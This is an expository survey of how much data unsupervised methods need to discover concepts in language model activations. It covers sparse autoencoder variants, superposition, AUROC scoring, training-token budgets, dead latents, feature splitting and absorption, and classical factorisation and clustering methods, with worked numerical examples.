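# How much data it takes to discover concepts in neural network activations

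## What the methods look for, and what counts as data

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and 4,096 in the larger Mistral-7B. Training determines what these numbers represent, so interpretability researchers have to work out their meaning afterwards.

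Several methods search activations for concepts without starting from a list of them. A concept is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that a person can name, such as "text about debugging". The methods use a large number of activations to build a dictionary, which is a set of directions or regions in the space of possible activations. Researchers hope that many of the dictionary's entries match concepts. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary.

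How much data such a search needs depends on whether one counts tokens of text or labelled examples. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) describes a clustering method that divides activation space into regions, each built around one observed activation. Rumbelow reports that it uses about a thousand times fewer tokens than comparable sparse autoencoders. However, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts per concept to find which region stands for it, and the reduction in tokens does not lower that number.

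### Concepts as directions

Most of these methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation for input x, w_j is the direction of concept j, and ρ_j(x) is how strongly x has that concept. The early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recounts, later work found directions of this kind in language models for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. Researchers could read these from the activations and could also change the model's behaviour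 by pushing activations along them.

The direction that carries a concept is not always the best direction for reading it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). Reading along (1, 0) gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" exactly.

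Finding a concept's direction is routine when someone has already named the concept. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the standard method, which is to collect inputs with and without the concept, fit a linear classifier to their activations, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. An unsupervised method has to estimate all the directions at once from the activations, without labels for which inputs contain a concept.

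Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) found that the months form a ring in Mistral-7B's activations, in calendar order, and that moving an activation around the ring changed which month the model predicted. An ordinary sparse autoencoder spread the months over a dozen dominant latents (dictionary entries). The number of entries a method returns is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts it has found.

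### More concepts than dimensions

An activation with 768 numbers has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a model of ordinary text presumably has to represent more than 768 features. (Researchers use "feature" for anything a network represents, whether or not a person can name it.) According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading along one direction also picks up a share of every overlapping feature that is present.

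The arrangement works because features are sparse, meaning that each input has only a few of them. In the smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through, a single number stores two features. Feature A adds 1 and feature B subtracts 1, so a positive value means A is present, a negative value means B is, and zero means neither is, unless both are present and cancel out. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this reading fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in 10,000. A decoder that takes the positive part for A and the negative part for B then recovers about 99% of the variance of each, while the best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

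Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. If only one is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto its direction gives t, and projecting it onto either of the other two gives −t/2, which a cut-off at zero removes. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as when none is present, so no method could distinguish those two inputs by their activations, however much data it had.

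As a result, single neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation, are often a bad place to look for concepts, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons don't prove that there is superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neurons and both feature directions are rotated together by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere with each other.

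The extent of superposition in real language models is less settled than its role in the field suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks built for the purpose and left open what carries over to larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the field's core hypotheses. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than that model has dimensions, and infers that their directions must be nearly orthogonal. This assumes that the model itself represents the extracted features. A large number of features is weak evidence for that, because researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in advance.

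### Discovery, detection and recovery

Reading a feature's value is a weaker result than knowing its direction. Shi and colleagues treat the two as separate claims, because a decoder can read a value accurately even when the data don't determine which set of directions produced the activations. Researchers who ask whether a method "finds concepts" may mean either claim or something else, and the amount of data needed depends on which they mean.

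Discovery means finding a concept that nobody specified beforehand. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which concepts predict how many people engage with a news headline. The answer may be an ordinary concept, such as surprise, and still count as a discovery, because the researcher could not have said in advance which concept mattered.

In detection, someone first names the concept, such as whether a text mentions dogs, and the method has to separate texts that have it from texts that do not. A person can supply labelled examples, so supervised methods can be compared fairly with unsupervised ones. Peng and colleagues argue that most of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders concern known concepts, and that the tool is better suited to discovery. Their position paper sorts published results into these two groups but does not test the explanation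 directly.

Recovery means finding the same dictionary entries on a second run or, in synthetic data, finding the entries that the experimenter put there. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on activations from a small model (Pythia 160M), using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder vectors (which determine when a latent is active) and between the two decoder vectors (the directions added to the reconstruction). By that rule, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

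In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that latents were more stable, reappearing in another run with a mean probability of about 0.75. They used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder vectors, which makes a match easier, so the two studies' results do not conflict. The latents that failed to reappear still spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. It seems that the runs often found the same part of activation space but divided it into different latents.

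Latents can be good detectors even when recovery is poor. Paulo and Belrose found latents that appeared in only one run but whose descriptions predicted well when they were active. That is acceptable for someone who wants a detector for one concept, but anyone who wants a complete inventory of what a model represents has to ask whether more training text would make the runs find the same latents.

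### Scoring detection with AUROC

A detector gives each text a score, which should be higher for texts with the concept than for texts without it. Activations belong to tokens, so the token scores have to be reduced to a single score for the text. Rumbelow, for example, takes the highest token score. The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0.

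Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each positive with each negative gives nine pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three negatives, and the positive at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.5. The positive scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.889.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare methods whose scores are on different scales. It also ignores how common the concept is, which can make a detector for a rare concept seem better than it is. For example, suppose a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, and a detector's cut-off catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives. In a million texts, the detector flags 900 correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of the texts it flags contain the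 concept, compared with about 95% on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

### Five budgets

The word "data" covers five separate budgets.

| Budget | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Construction tokens | Unlabelled activations that go into building the dictionary |
| Selection labels | Labelled examples for choosing which existing entry stands for a named concept |
| Fitting labels | Labelled examples for computing a new direction or classifier for a named concept |
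| Naming examples | Texts that a person or a language model reads to say what an entry stands for |
| Test examples | Labelled examples, kept apart from the rest, for measuring accuracy |

The amounts of construction data and labeled data differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose's experiment used 8 billion tokens for construction, and Dalili and Mahdavi's Mistral-7B dictionary used 500 million. Labeled examples number in the dozens or hundreds. Rumbelow used 144 texts per concept, half positive and half negative, and the test set, from a public benchmark of 500 concepts, has another 72 for each. Token counts also make the construction data look more varied than it is. A million tokens cut into passages of 128 tokens gives fewer than 8,000 passages, and a rare concept may occur in none of them.

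Researchers can use labels to fit a new direction or to select an entry from an existing dictionary. With the same 144 texts, they can subtract the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives to get a new direction, a method known as difference in means. Or they can score every entry of a finished dictionary and keep the best. The second procedure uses no labels to build the dictionary, but it does use them to choose the detector.

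Selection has its own risk, because a large dictionary offers many chances of a lucky match. With three positive and three negative texts, an entry whose scores are pure noise has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the positives above all the negatives. In a dictionary of 16,384 such entries, about 800 would score a perfect AUROC on those six texts. With 72 of each, the chance of a perfect score from noise is practically zero. The number of labels needed for selection therefore depends on the number of candidates, and a method with a smaller dictionary has a slight advantage unrelated to the quality of its entries.

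Naming a dictionary's entries also takes examples, which are easy to forget because language models now do most of the reading. In the procedure Peng and colleagues describe, a language model sees texts on which an entry scores high and texts on which it scores low, proposes what the high-scoring texts share, and then annotates more texts so that researchers can check the proposal. Paulo and Belrose checked each description on 100 sequences where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that is about 6.5 million checks. Discovery requires these examples because an entry can't be named as a concept until it has been described.

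Sample efficiency is the amount of data a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. Published comparisons often don't include both the amount needed and the target accuracy. Rumbelow's factor of a thousand compares the number of tokens two methods used, but it doesn't show how few tokens a sparse autoencoder needs. Finding that minimum requires training the autoencoder on less and less text until its accuracy falls below the target.

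### Why construction tokens cost money

Unlabelled text is easy to get, but turning it into activations requires a forward pass, that is, running the model over the text. For a large model, this can take more compute than everything the dictionary method does afterwards. Dalili and Mahdavi timed both steps on Mistral-7B using SASA, their variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each entry is a small subspace instead of a single direction. Producing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as SASA's forward and backward passes on them, averaged over 20 runs.

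The ratio is specific to that set-up. The timing covers a full pass through Mistral-7B, although the activations came from layer 8 of 32. Stopping the pass there would save roughly three quarters of the work and bring the ratio down to about six. A larger dictionary would lower it further, because training would take longer, and a larger model would raise it. Researchers can also spread the work of collecting activations over several dictionaries by storing the activations and reusing them, but 500 million activations of 4,096 numbers each, at two bytes per number, fill about 4 terabytes.

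Still, at 25 to 1, a method that cut training time to zero but used the same number of activations would save about 4% of the total time, while one that needed half as many activations would save half.

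## Sparse autoencoders and the amount of text they are trained on

Published sparse autoencoders have been trained on between 300 million and 40 billion tokens per dictionary. They need so much text in large part because each latent learns only from the tokens where it is active.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f with one number per latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write them as

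f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so the decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. The function σ sets most of the values to zero. In the original version it is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, so every active latent increases the loss. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly in countless ways, and directions that match concepts would not give a lower loss than the others.

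For example, suppose a sparse autoencoder receives the activation x = (2, 1) and has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). It has no biases, and each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, as they do when McDougall and colleagues start training. The encoder computes 2, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6), which is too large because the first two directions overlap. The squared error is 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, so the loss is 2.2.

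The training step then changes each weight slightly to lower the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the first latent's encoder weights go from (1, 0) to (0.95, −0.025) and the second's from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.55, 0.775). Their decoder directions turn slightly away from each other. Training also rescales these directions to length one, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening their directions. On the same activation, both latents now have the value 1.875, and the loss is about 1.53.

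The third latent has not changed, because its value was zero and a small change to its weights would have kept it at zero and left the loss unchanged. Real training averages the loss over a batch of tokens (4,096 at a time for Gemma Scope 2), but a latent that is inactive on every token in the batch still gets no update from it.

### How the versions enforce sparsity

The penalty in the ReLU version grows with a latent's value, so training shrinks even the values of latents that should be active. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) replaces the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error.

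BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Suppose the encoder computes 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 for one token and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for another. TopK with k = 2 keeps the two largest values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which gives the first token three latents and the second token one. After training, a fixed threshold for each latent replaces the comparison across the batch, so that a latent's value on one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch.

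JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start, and each latent learns its own. The function sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents, written ‖f‖₀, so a strongly active latent adds no more to the penalty than a weak one. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses an approximate slope near the threshold. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared distance from a target number of active latents, and add a second penalty on latents that are active too often. With a strong enough setting, they could eliminate every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

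The Matryoshka version changes the reconstruction term and can use any of these rules for sparsity. Each nested part of the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own, for example the first 1,000 latents, then the first 4,000, then all of them. The early latents therefore have to cover broad, common features. As expected, McDougall and colleagues found that early latents in Gemma Scope 2 were active more often than later ones, though not in strict order.

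The choice between versions of the sparse autoencoder affects which concepts its dictionary can contain. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. TopK can separate concepts by angle, but it gives every token the same number of latents, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. A concept that doesn't suit the chosen version may be missing from the dictionary however much text the autoencoder is trained on.

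### Rare concepts and the number of updates

The average number of tokens on which a latent is active equals the number of training tokens times the number of active latents per token, divided by the number of latents. Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on 300 million tokens of GPT-2 activations, with 120 latents active per token, so the average latent was active on about 1.5 million tokens.

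The average is misleading for rare concepts. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens, those 300 million tokens contain it about 300 times. At 4,096 tokens per batch, training takes roughly 73,000 steps, and the concept appears in only about 300 of them. It also has little influence on the loss, because the loss is averaged over tokens. A latent that slightly improves the reconstruction of commas may lower the loss more than one that captures the rare concept perfectly.

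Latents that are rarely active may also be the ones people most want. McDougall and colleagues scored latents by how well a language model could predict from a short description when they were active. Latents that were active less often scored slightly better.

Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens their autoencoders needed before the reconstruction error stopped falling. This grew with the number of latents n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. An autoencoder with ten times as many latents therefore needed about four times as many tokens, or less than half as many per latent. They point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the training signal per latent would approach zero. Larger language models also needed autoencoders with more latents to reach the same error, so the number of tokens required also rises with the size of the language model.

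These exponents describe how the reconstruction error converges. Since common features dominate that error, it could level off while latents for rare concepts are still changing.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop being active on any token. They then get no updates, so they usually stay inactive and waste computation. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of their latents died. They also cite an autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024, in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

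Gao and colleagues found two remedies. One is to start with encoder weights equal to the decoder directions, as in the example above. The other is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents something to learn from. After the ordinary reconstruction there is an error left over, e = x − x̂, which was (−1.2, −0.6) in the example. The method takes the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs, uses them to build an estimate ê of that error, and adds

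α‖e − ê‖²

to the loss. The dead latents now receive updates that turn them towards whatever the living ones have failed to reconstruct. In the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for the Qwen language models, used the same loss with α = 1/32 and ended with a negligible number of dead latents in almost every dictionary.

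A low count of dead latents doesn't show that the dictionary has learned rare concepts. The auxiliary loss trains latents on the remaining errors, and common errors dominate those too. The test for dead latents can also misclassify ones that work. If a concept occurs at random, on average once in 10 million tokens, a latent that detects it perfectly still has about a 37% chance of being inactive over any given 10 million tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi applied their auxiliary loss on GPT-2 after only 100 inactive steps, or about 410,000 tokens. A perfect latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens has about a two in three chance of being inactive for that long. The auxiliary loss might then pull the latent away from its concept, but none of these studies tested this.

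### Splitting and absorption

Training on more text does not fix every problem with a dictionary. One such problem is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a narrow dictionary is split into several more specific latents in a wider one. This can be harmless, as when latents for commas and full stops replace a latent for punctuation. It is more of a problem when the new latents have no meaning of their own, which can happen if the concept takes up more than one dimension.

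Some concepts have activations that form a circle, as the months do in Mistral-7B. If only one latent can be active at a time, reconstructing every point to within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents spaced around the circle, and getting within 1% takes 315. If two can be active at once, four latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction, one in each direction along two axes. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that when a concept has d dimensions and only k < d latents can be active for it, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the permitted error relative to the size of the activation.

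The ReLU version's penalty encourages splitting even when enough latents can be active. To reconstruct a point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between two axes, the two axis latents must each have a value of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing at it would have a value of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a latent lowers the average loss, even though the axis latents could already reconstruct every point. The proof assumes that each activation gets the best possible latent values. It applies only to this penalty, so it doesn't show that TopK training must split concepts.

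Splitting also leaves less training text for each latent. If 32 latents share a circle evenly, each is active on only 1/32 of the concept's tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi use this to derive a lower bound on the number of samples needed to reach every piece.

Absorption is a related fault, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, an autoencoder might have one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but a single latent whose direction combines the two can represent the word alone. If the two directions are at right angles and have length one, the ReLU penalty is 2 for using both latents and 1.41 for using the combined one. Under TopK, using the combined latent allows another latent to be active. The general latent then looks like a detector for words that begin with S, but it does not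 activate on "short".

These gaps matter for detection because they are hard to predict from the latent's description. Longer training may widen them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one configuration, a BatchTopK dictionary for the model Qwen3-8B, the absorption score rose from 2.6% after 5 million tokens to 12% after 500 million.

### Small subspaces instead of single directions

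Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA, the variant with a subspace for each entry, arranges its latents in groups. The encoder computes a low-dimensional vector for each group, and SASA keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms. Latents in an active group can take any values without a sparsity penalty, so training doesn't reward adding a separate latent in the direction of each month. A penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of each group's combined encoder and decoder matrix shrinks the dimensions that the group doesn't need.

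An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared SASA with three ordinary sparse autoencoders, each trained on 300 million tokens. Every dictionary had 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active values per token. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six, and it kept 20 groups per token. Each version was trained with three random seeds.

| Measure | SASA | Ordinary sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
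| Full absorption on first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK, the best of the three) |
| Mean absorption on ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% (the best of the three) |
| Predicting the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK, the best of the three) |
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.6% to 99.7% |
| AutoInterp | 83.2% | 86.3% to 88.4% |

Full absorption is the share of cases in which all of a letter's main latents fall below the benchmark's activation threshold while another latent carries much of the letter's representation. For member prediction, the researchers chose the entry that best detected a family, such as weekdays, and fitted a linear classifier on its values to predict which weekday the text mentioned. The ordinary autoencoders could use up to six latents, so that neither method had more directions available.

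SASA and the ordinary autoencoders were trained on the same amount of text, so that can't explain the large differences in absorption and member prediction. However, SASA had a warm-up period for the learning rate and received normalised activations, while the ordinary autoencoders had neither. The family measure also counts the contribution of a whole SASA group but of only a single ordinary latent. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the groups to two directions each, absorption on the families rose to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary autoencoder. SASA's advantage on that measure therefore seems to depend on wide groups, which could be because the theory is right or because the scoring favours them. On first letters, where they scored individual latents for every method, SASA's mean absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

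SASA does worse on reconstruction and interpretability. The reconstruction score measures how well the language model predicts the next token when it runs on rebuilt activations, with 0% for replacing the activations with zeros and 100% for leaving them unchanged. The drop from 99.6% to 98.7% means about three times as much damage to the model's predictions (1.3% of the damage from zeroing the activations, against 0.4%). Gao and colleagues warn that this scale makes every method look good, because zeroing the activations is so destructive. Their own 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that autoencoder inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

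AutoInterp measures how well a description written by a language model predicts when an entry is active. A group that responds to days, months, years and seasons is harder to describe in one phrase than a latent that responds to Tuesdays. SASA leaves fewer gaps in detection, but each group takes more work to interpret.

### Published training budgets

The largest published figure is 40 billion tokens, which Gao and colleagues used to train their autoencoder for GPT-4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the biggest public effort of that year, trained more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, using over 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3. Its model card, reproduced on AlphaNeural's *gemma scope* page, lists the number of tokens for each width. Academic projects often use far less text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of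 Analysis* (2025) used 300 million tokens for each of its GPT-2 dictionaries, the smallest of which has 768 latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set aside 90% of a sample of 10 billion tokens for training.

| Source | Language model | Width | Construction tokens per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion |
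| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 16,384 | 4 billion |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | about 1 million | 16 billion |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | GPT-2 Small | 768 upwards | 300 million |
| McDougall and colleagues (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | not stated |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | 32,000 to 128,000 | none given in its training section |
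| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 and 65,000 | about 9 billion set aside |
| Dalili and Mahdavi (SASA) | GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | 300 million |
| Dalili and Mahdavi (SASA) | Mistral-7B | 32,768 | 500 million |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3-8B | 64,000 | 500 million, as the baseline for smaller budgets |

Wider dictionaries were mostly trained on fewer tokens per latent. Gemma Scope used about 244,000 tokens per latent at its narrowest width and 15,000 at its widest, and the GPT-4 autoencoder used about 2,500. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries had 64 times as many latents as its narrowest and were trained on four times as many tokens. By the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-2, the widest would need about 12 times as many tokens as the narrowest to converge. The exponent might differ for Gemma Scope, which used JumpReLU autoencoders on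 other models. If it is similar, either the narrow dictionaries had more text than they needed or the wide ones had too little, and it's unclear which from the token counts alone.

On the outputs of attention layers, He and colleagues found that dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the language model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000 at the same sparsity. They suggest that splitting and absorption are the cause but did not test this. Another possible cause is undertraining, with too little text per latent.

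Gemma Scope 2, one of the most extensive recent releases, can't be compared in this way because its paper gives learning rates, batch sizes and widths but not the number of training tokens. For the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries for the base models and continued training on chat text, so a full count would have to include the earlier training. Smaller studies sometimes use the default settings of their training software. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for its Qwen3 dictionaries, and its appendix on training names the dataset but not the number of tokens.

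Gao and colleagues come closest to justifying an amount of training text. They compared training until the error stops falling with stopping at the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, and thought the ideal lay somewhere in between. Both methods rely on reconstruction error, which is a poor measure of whether any latent detects a given concept.

They also tested this more directly. For each of 61 labelled classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, they fitted a one-variable classifier to each latent and recorded the best result. On GPT-4, the average of these results kept improving throughout training, although the training used no labels. More tokens helped these autoencoders represent named concepts, but we can't tell from this average whether the last billion tokens helped enough to justify the compute used to produce their activations.

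## Dictionaries built by factorisation, clustering and greedy selection

Sparse autoencoders are a recent way of solving an older problem. Put n activations in the rows of a matrix A. The task is to find a dictionary D, with one entry in each row, and a matrix of codes Z, which holds the amount of each entry in each activation, such that

A ≈ ZD

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) formulate k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders as the same problem under different constraints.

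The constraints matter because the formula alone doesn't determine the dictionary. For any invertible matrix R, ZD = (ZR)(R⁻¹D), so one can mix the entries together, adjust the codes to match, and get the same reconstruction. More data doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Each method picks out a dictionary by restricting the codes or the entries, and it finds concepts only if they fit the restriction.

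### Four classical methods

In the earlier example, "cat" added (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" added (0.6, 0.8). If each concept appears in half of the texts, independently of the other, the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8) are equally common. The four classical methods, including independent component analysis (ICA), give different dictionaries for these activations.

| Method | Constraint | Entries found in the example |
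|---|---|---|
| PCA | Entries at right angles, in order of the variance they explain | (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89) |
| k-means | One entry per activation, always with code 1 | The four activations themselves, if allowed four entries |
| NMF | No negative numbers in the codes or the entries | (1, 0), and any direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) |
| ICA | Codes statistically independent of one another | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), up to sign and length |

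PCA doesn't find separate directions for cats and happiness. Its first direction responds equally to both, and its second measures the difference between them. PCA explains the most variance possible with a given number of directions, which makes it good for compression, but it can't return more directions than the activation has dimensions, and nearly every activation uses nearly all of those directions. It can also work on very little data if someone has already chosen the concept. The PCA baseline in the 500-concept benchmark that Rumbelow used computes a direction from the 72 positive texts for one concept.

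K-means reconstructs the example perfectly, but it learns one entry for each combination of concepts rather than separate entries for "cat" and "happy", so ten independent concepts would need 1,024 clusters. The method suits concepts that exclude one another, such as the language of a text, and it cannot represent how strongly a concept is present.

With NMF, entries can only add to one another, which fits the idea that a concept is either absent or present to some degree. NMF still allows more than one dictionary in the example. The dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs everything, but it gives a happy text a weight of 0.6 on the cat entry. NMF also requires activations without negative numbers. Many image classifiers produce such activations, but language model activations usually have both signs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues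 (2024) used NMF on three image datasets with about 5,000 to 2 million training images, and extracted between 200 and 3,000 concepts. A classifier that used only the 3,000 ImageNet concepts, with an average of 21 per image, reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network. The concepts therefore kept most of the information needed to classify the images, but this accuracy doesn't show that each entry matches a concept a person would name.

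ICA needs concepts that occur independently and whose strengths don't follow a normal distribution, and it succeeds in the example because both conditions hold there. "Dog" and "animal" violate the first, since one implies the other. Standard ICA also can't separate more concepts than there are dimensions, which is the case the superposition hypothesis describes. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) still unmix activations but replace independence with sparsity. They argue that a language model's activation is roughly a linear mixture of the logarithms of concept probabilities, provided that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts it contains. The codes are then log-probabilities, and a code of zero means that a concept is certainly present, so they apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead.

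Fel and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with two variants of NMF that accept negative activations, on four image models. At a given level of sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed activations better. They also had far more training, with up to 250 million tokens per pass and 50 passes. Classical methods usually work on the whole dataset at once, which makes them hard to train at this scale.

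The classical dictionaries changed less than autoencoders did between runs with different random seeds. For a TopK autoencoder on the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched entries was only about 0.5. Fel and colleagues read this as roughly half of the concepts reappearing in a rerun, but the average would be the same if every entry had rotated by 60°. They made the autoencoders about as stable as the classical methods, without worse reconstruction, by building each dictionary entry as a weighted average of observed activations and allowing small deviations from it.

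### K-SVD and DB-KSVD

Sparsity resolves the ambiguity that NMF left in the example. The dictionary (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) needs four non-zero codes to represent the four activations, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs five. But adding a third entry to the first dictionary, in the direction of (1.6, 0.8), reduces the number to three, because that entry alone can represent a happy cat. The same incentive to use fewer non-zero codes produces absorption in sparse autoencoders, so changing the algorithm doesn't remove it.

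K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns a sparse dictionary without training an encoder. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a generalisation of k-means in which each activation can belong to several clusters. The algorithm alternates between computing the codes and improving the dictionary entries.

K-SVD can compute the codes by matching pursuit, which picks the entry whose dot product with the activation is largest in absolute value, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats on what is left. For the activation (2, 1) and the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), the sparse autoencoder in the earlier example returned (3.2, 1.6). In matching pursuit, the first two directions tie with a dot product of 2. Choosing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the dot products become 0, 0.8 and −1. Choosing the third direction, with a code of −1, then leaves nothing. The autoencoder overshot because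 its encoder computed every dot product from the original activation instead of from what was left. Matching pursuit can also leave an error, because it never revises an earlier choice. If it had started with (0.6, 0.8), the squared error after two steps would have been 0.36.

To improve an entry, K-SVD takes the activations that use it and computes what the other entries leave unexplained. It then replaces the entry with the direction that best explains this remainder. Suppose two activations use the entry (1, 0), and the other entries leave (2, 1) and (4, 2) unexplained. K-SVD replaces (1, 0) with (0.89, 0.45), which fully explains both remainders.

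According to the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers who introduced sparse autoencoders for this purpose in 2023 chose them over such algorithms partly because autoencoders scale easily to very large datasets. They also worried that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself can't access. The model computes its next layer in one step, so it can't run a long search.

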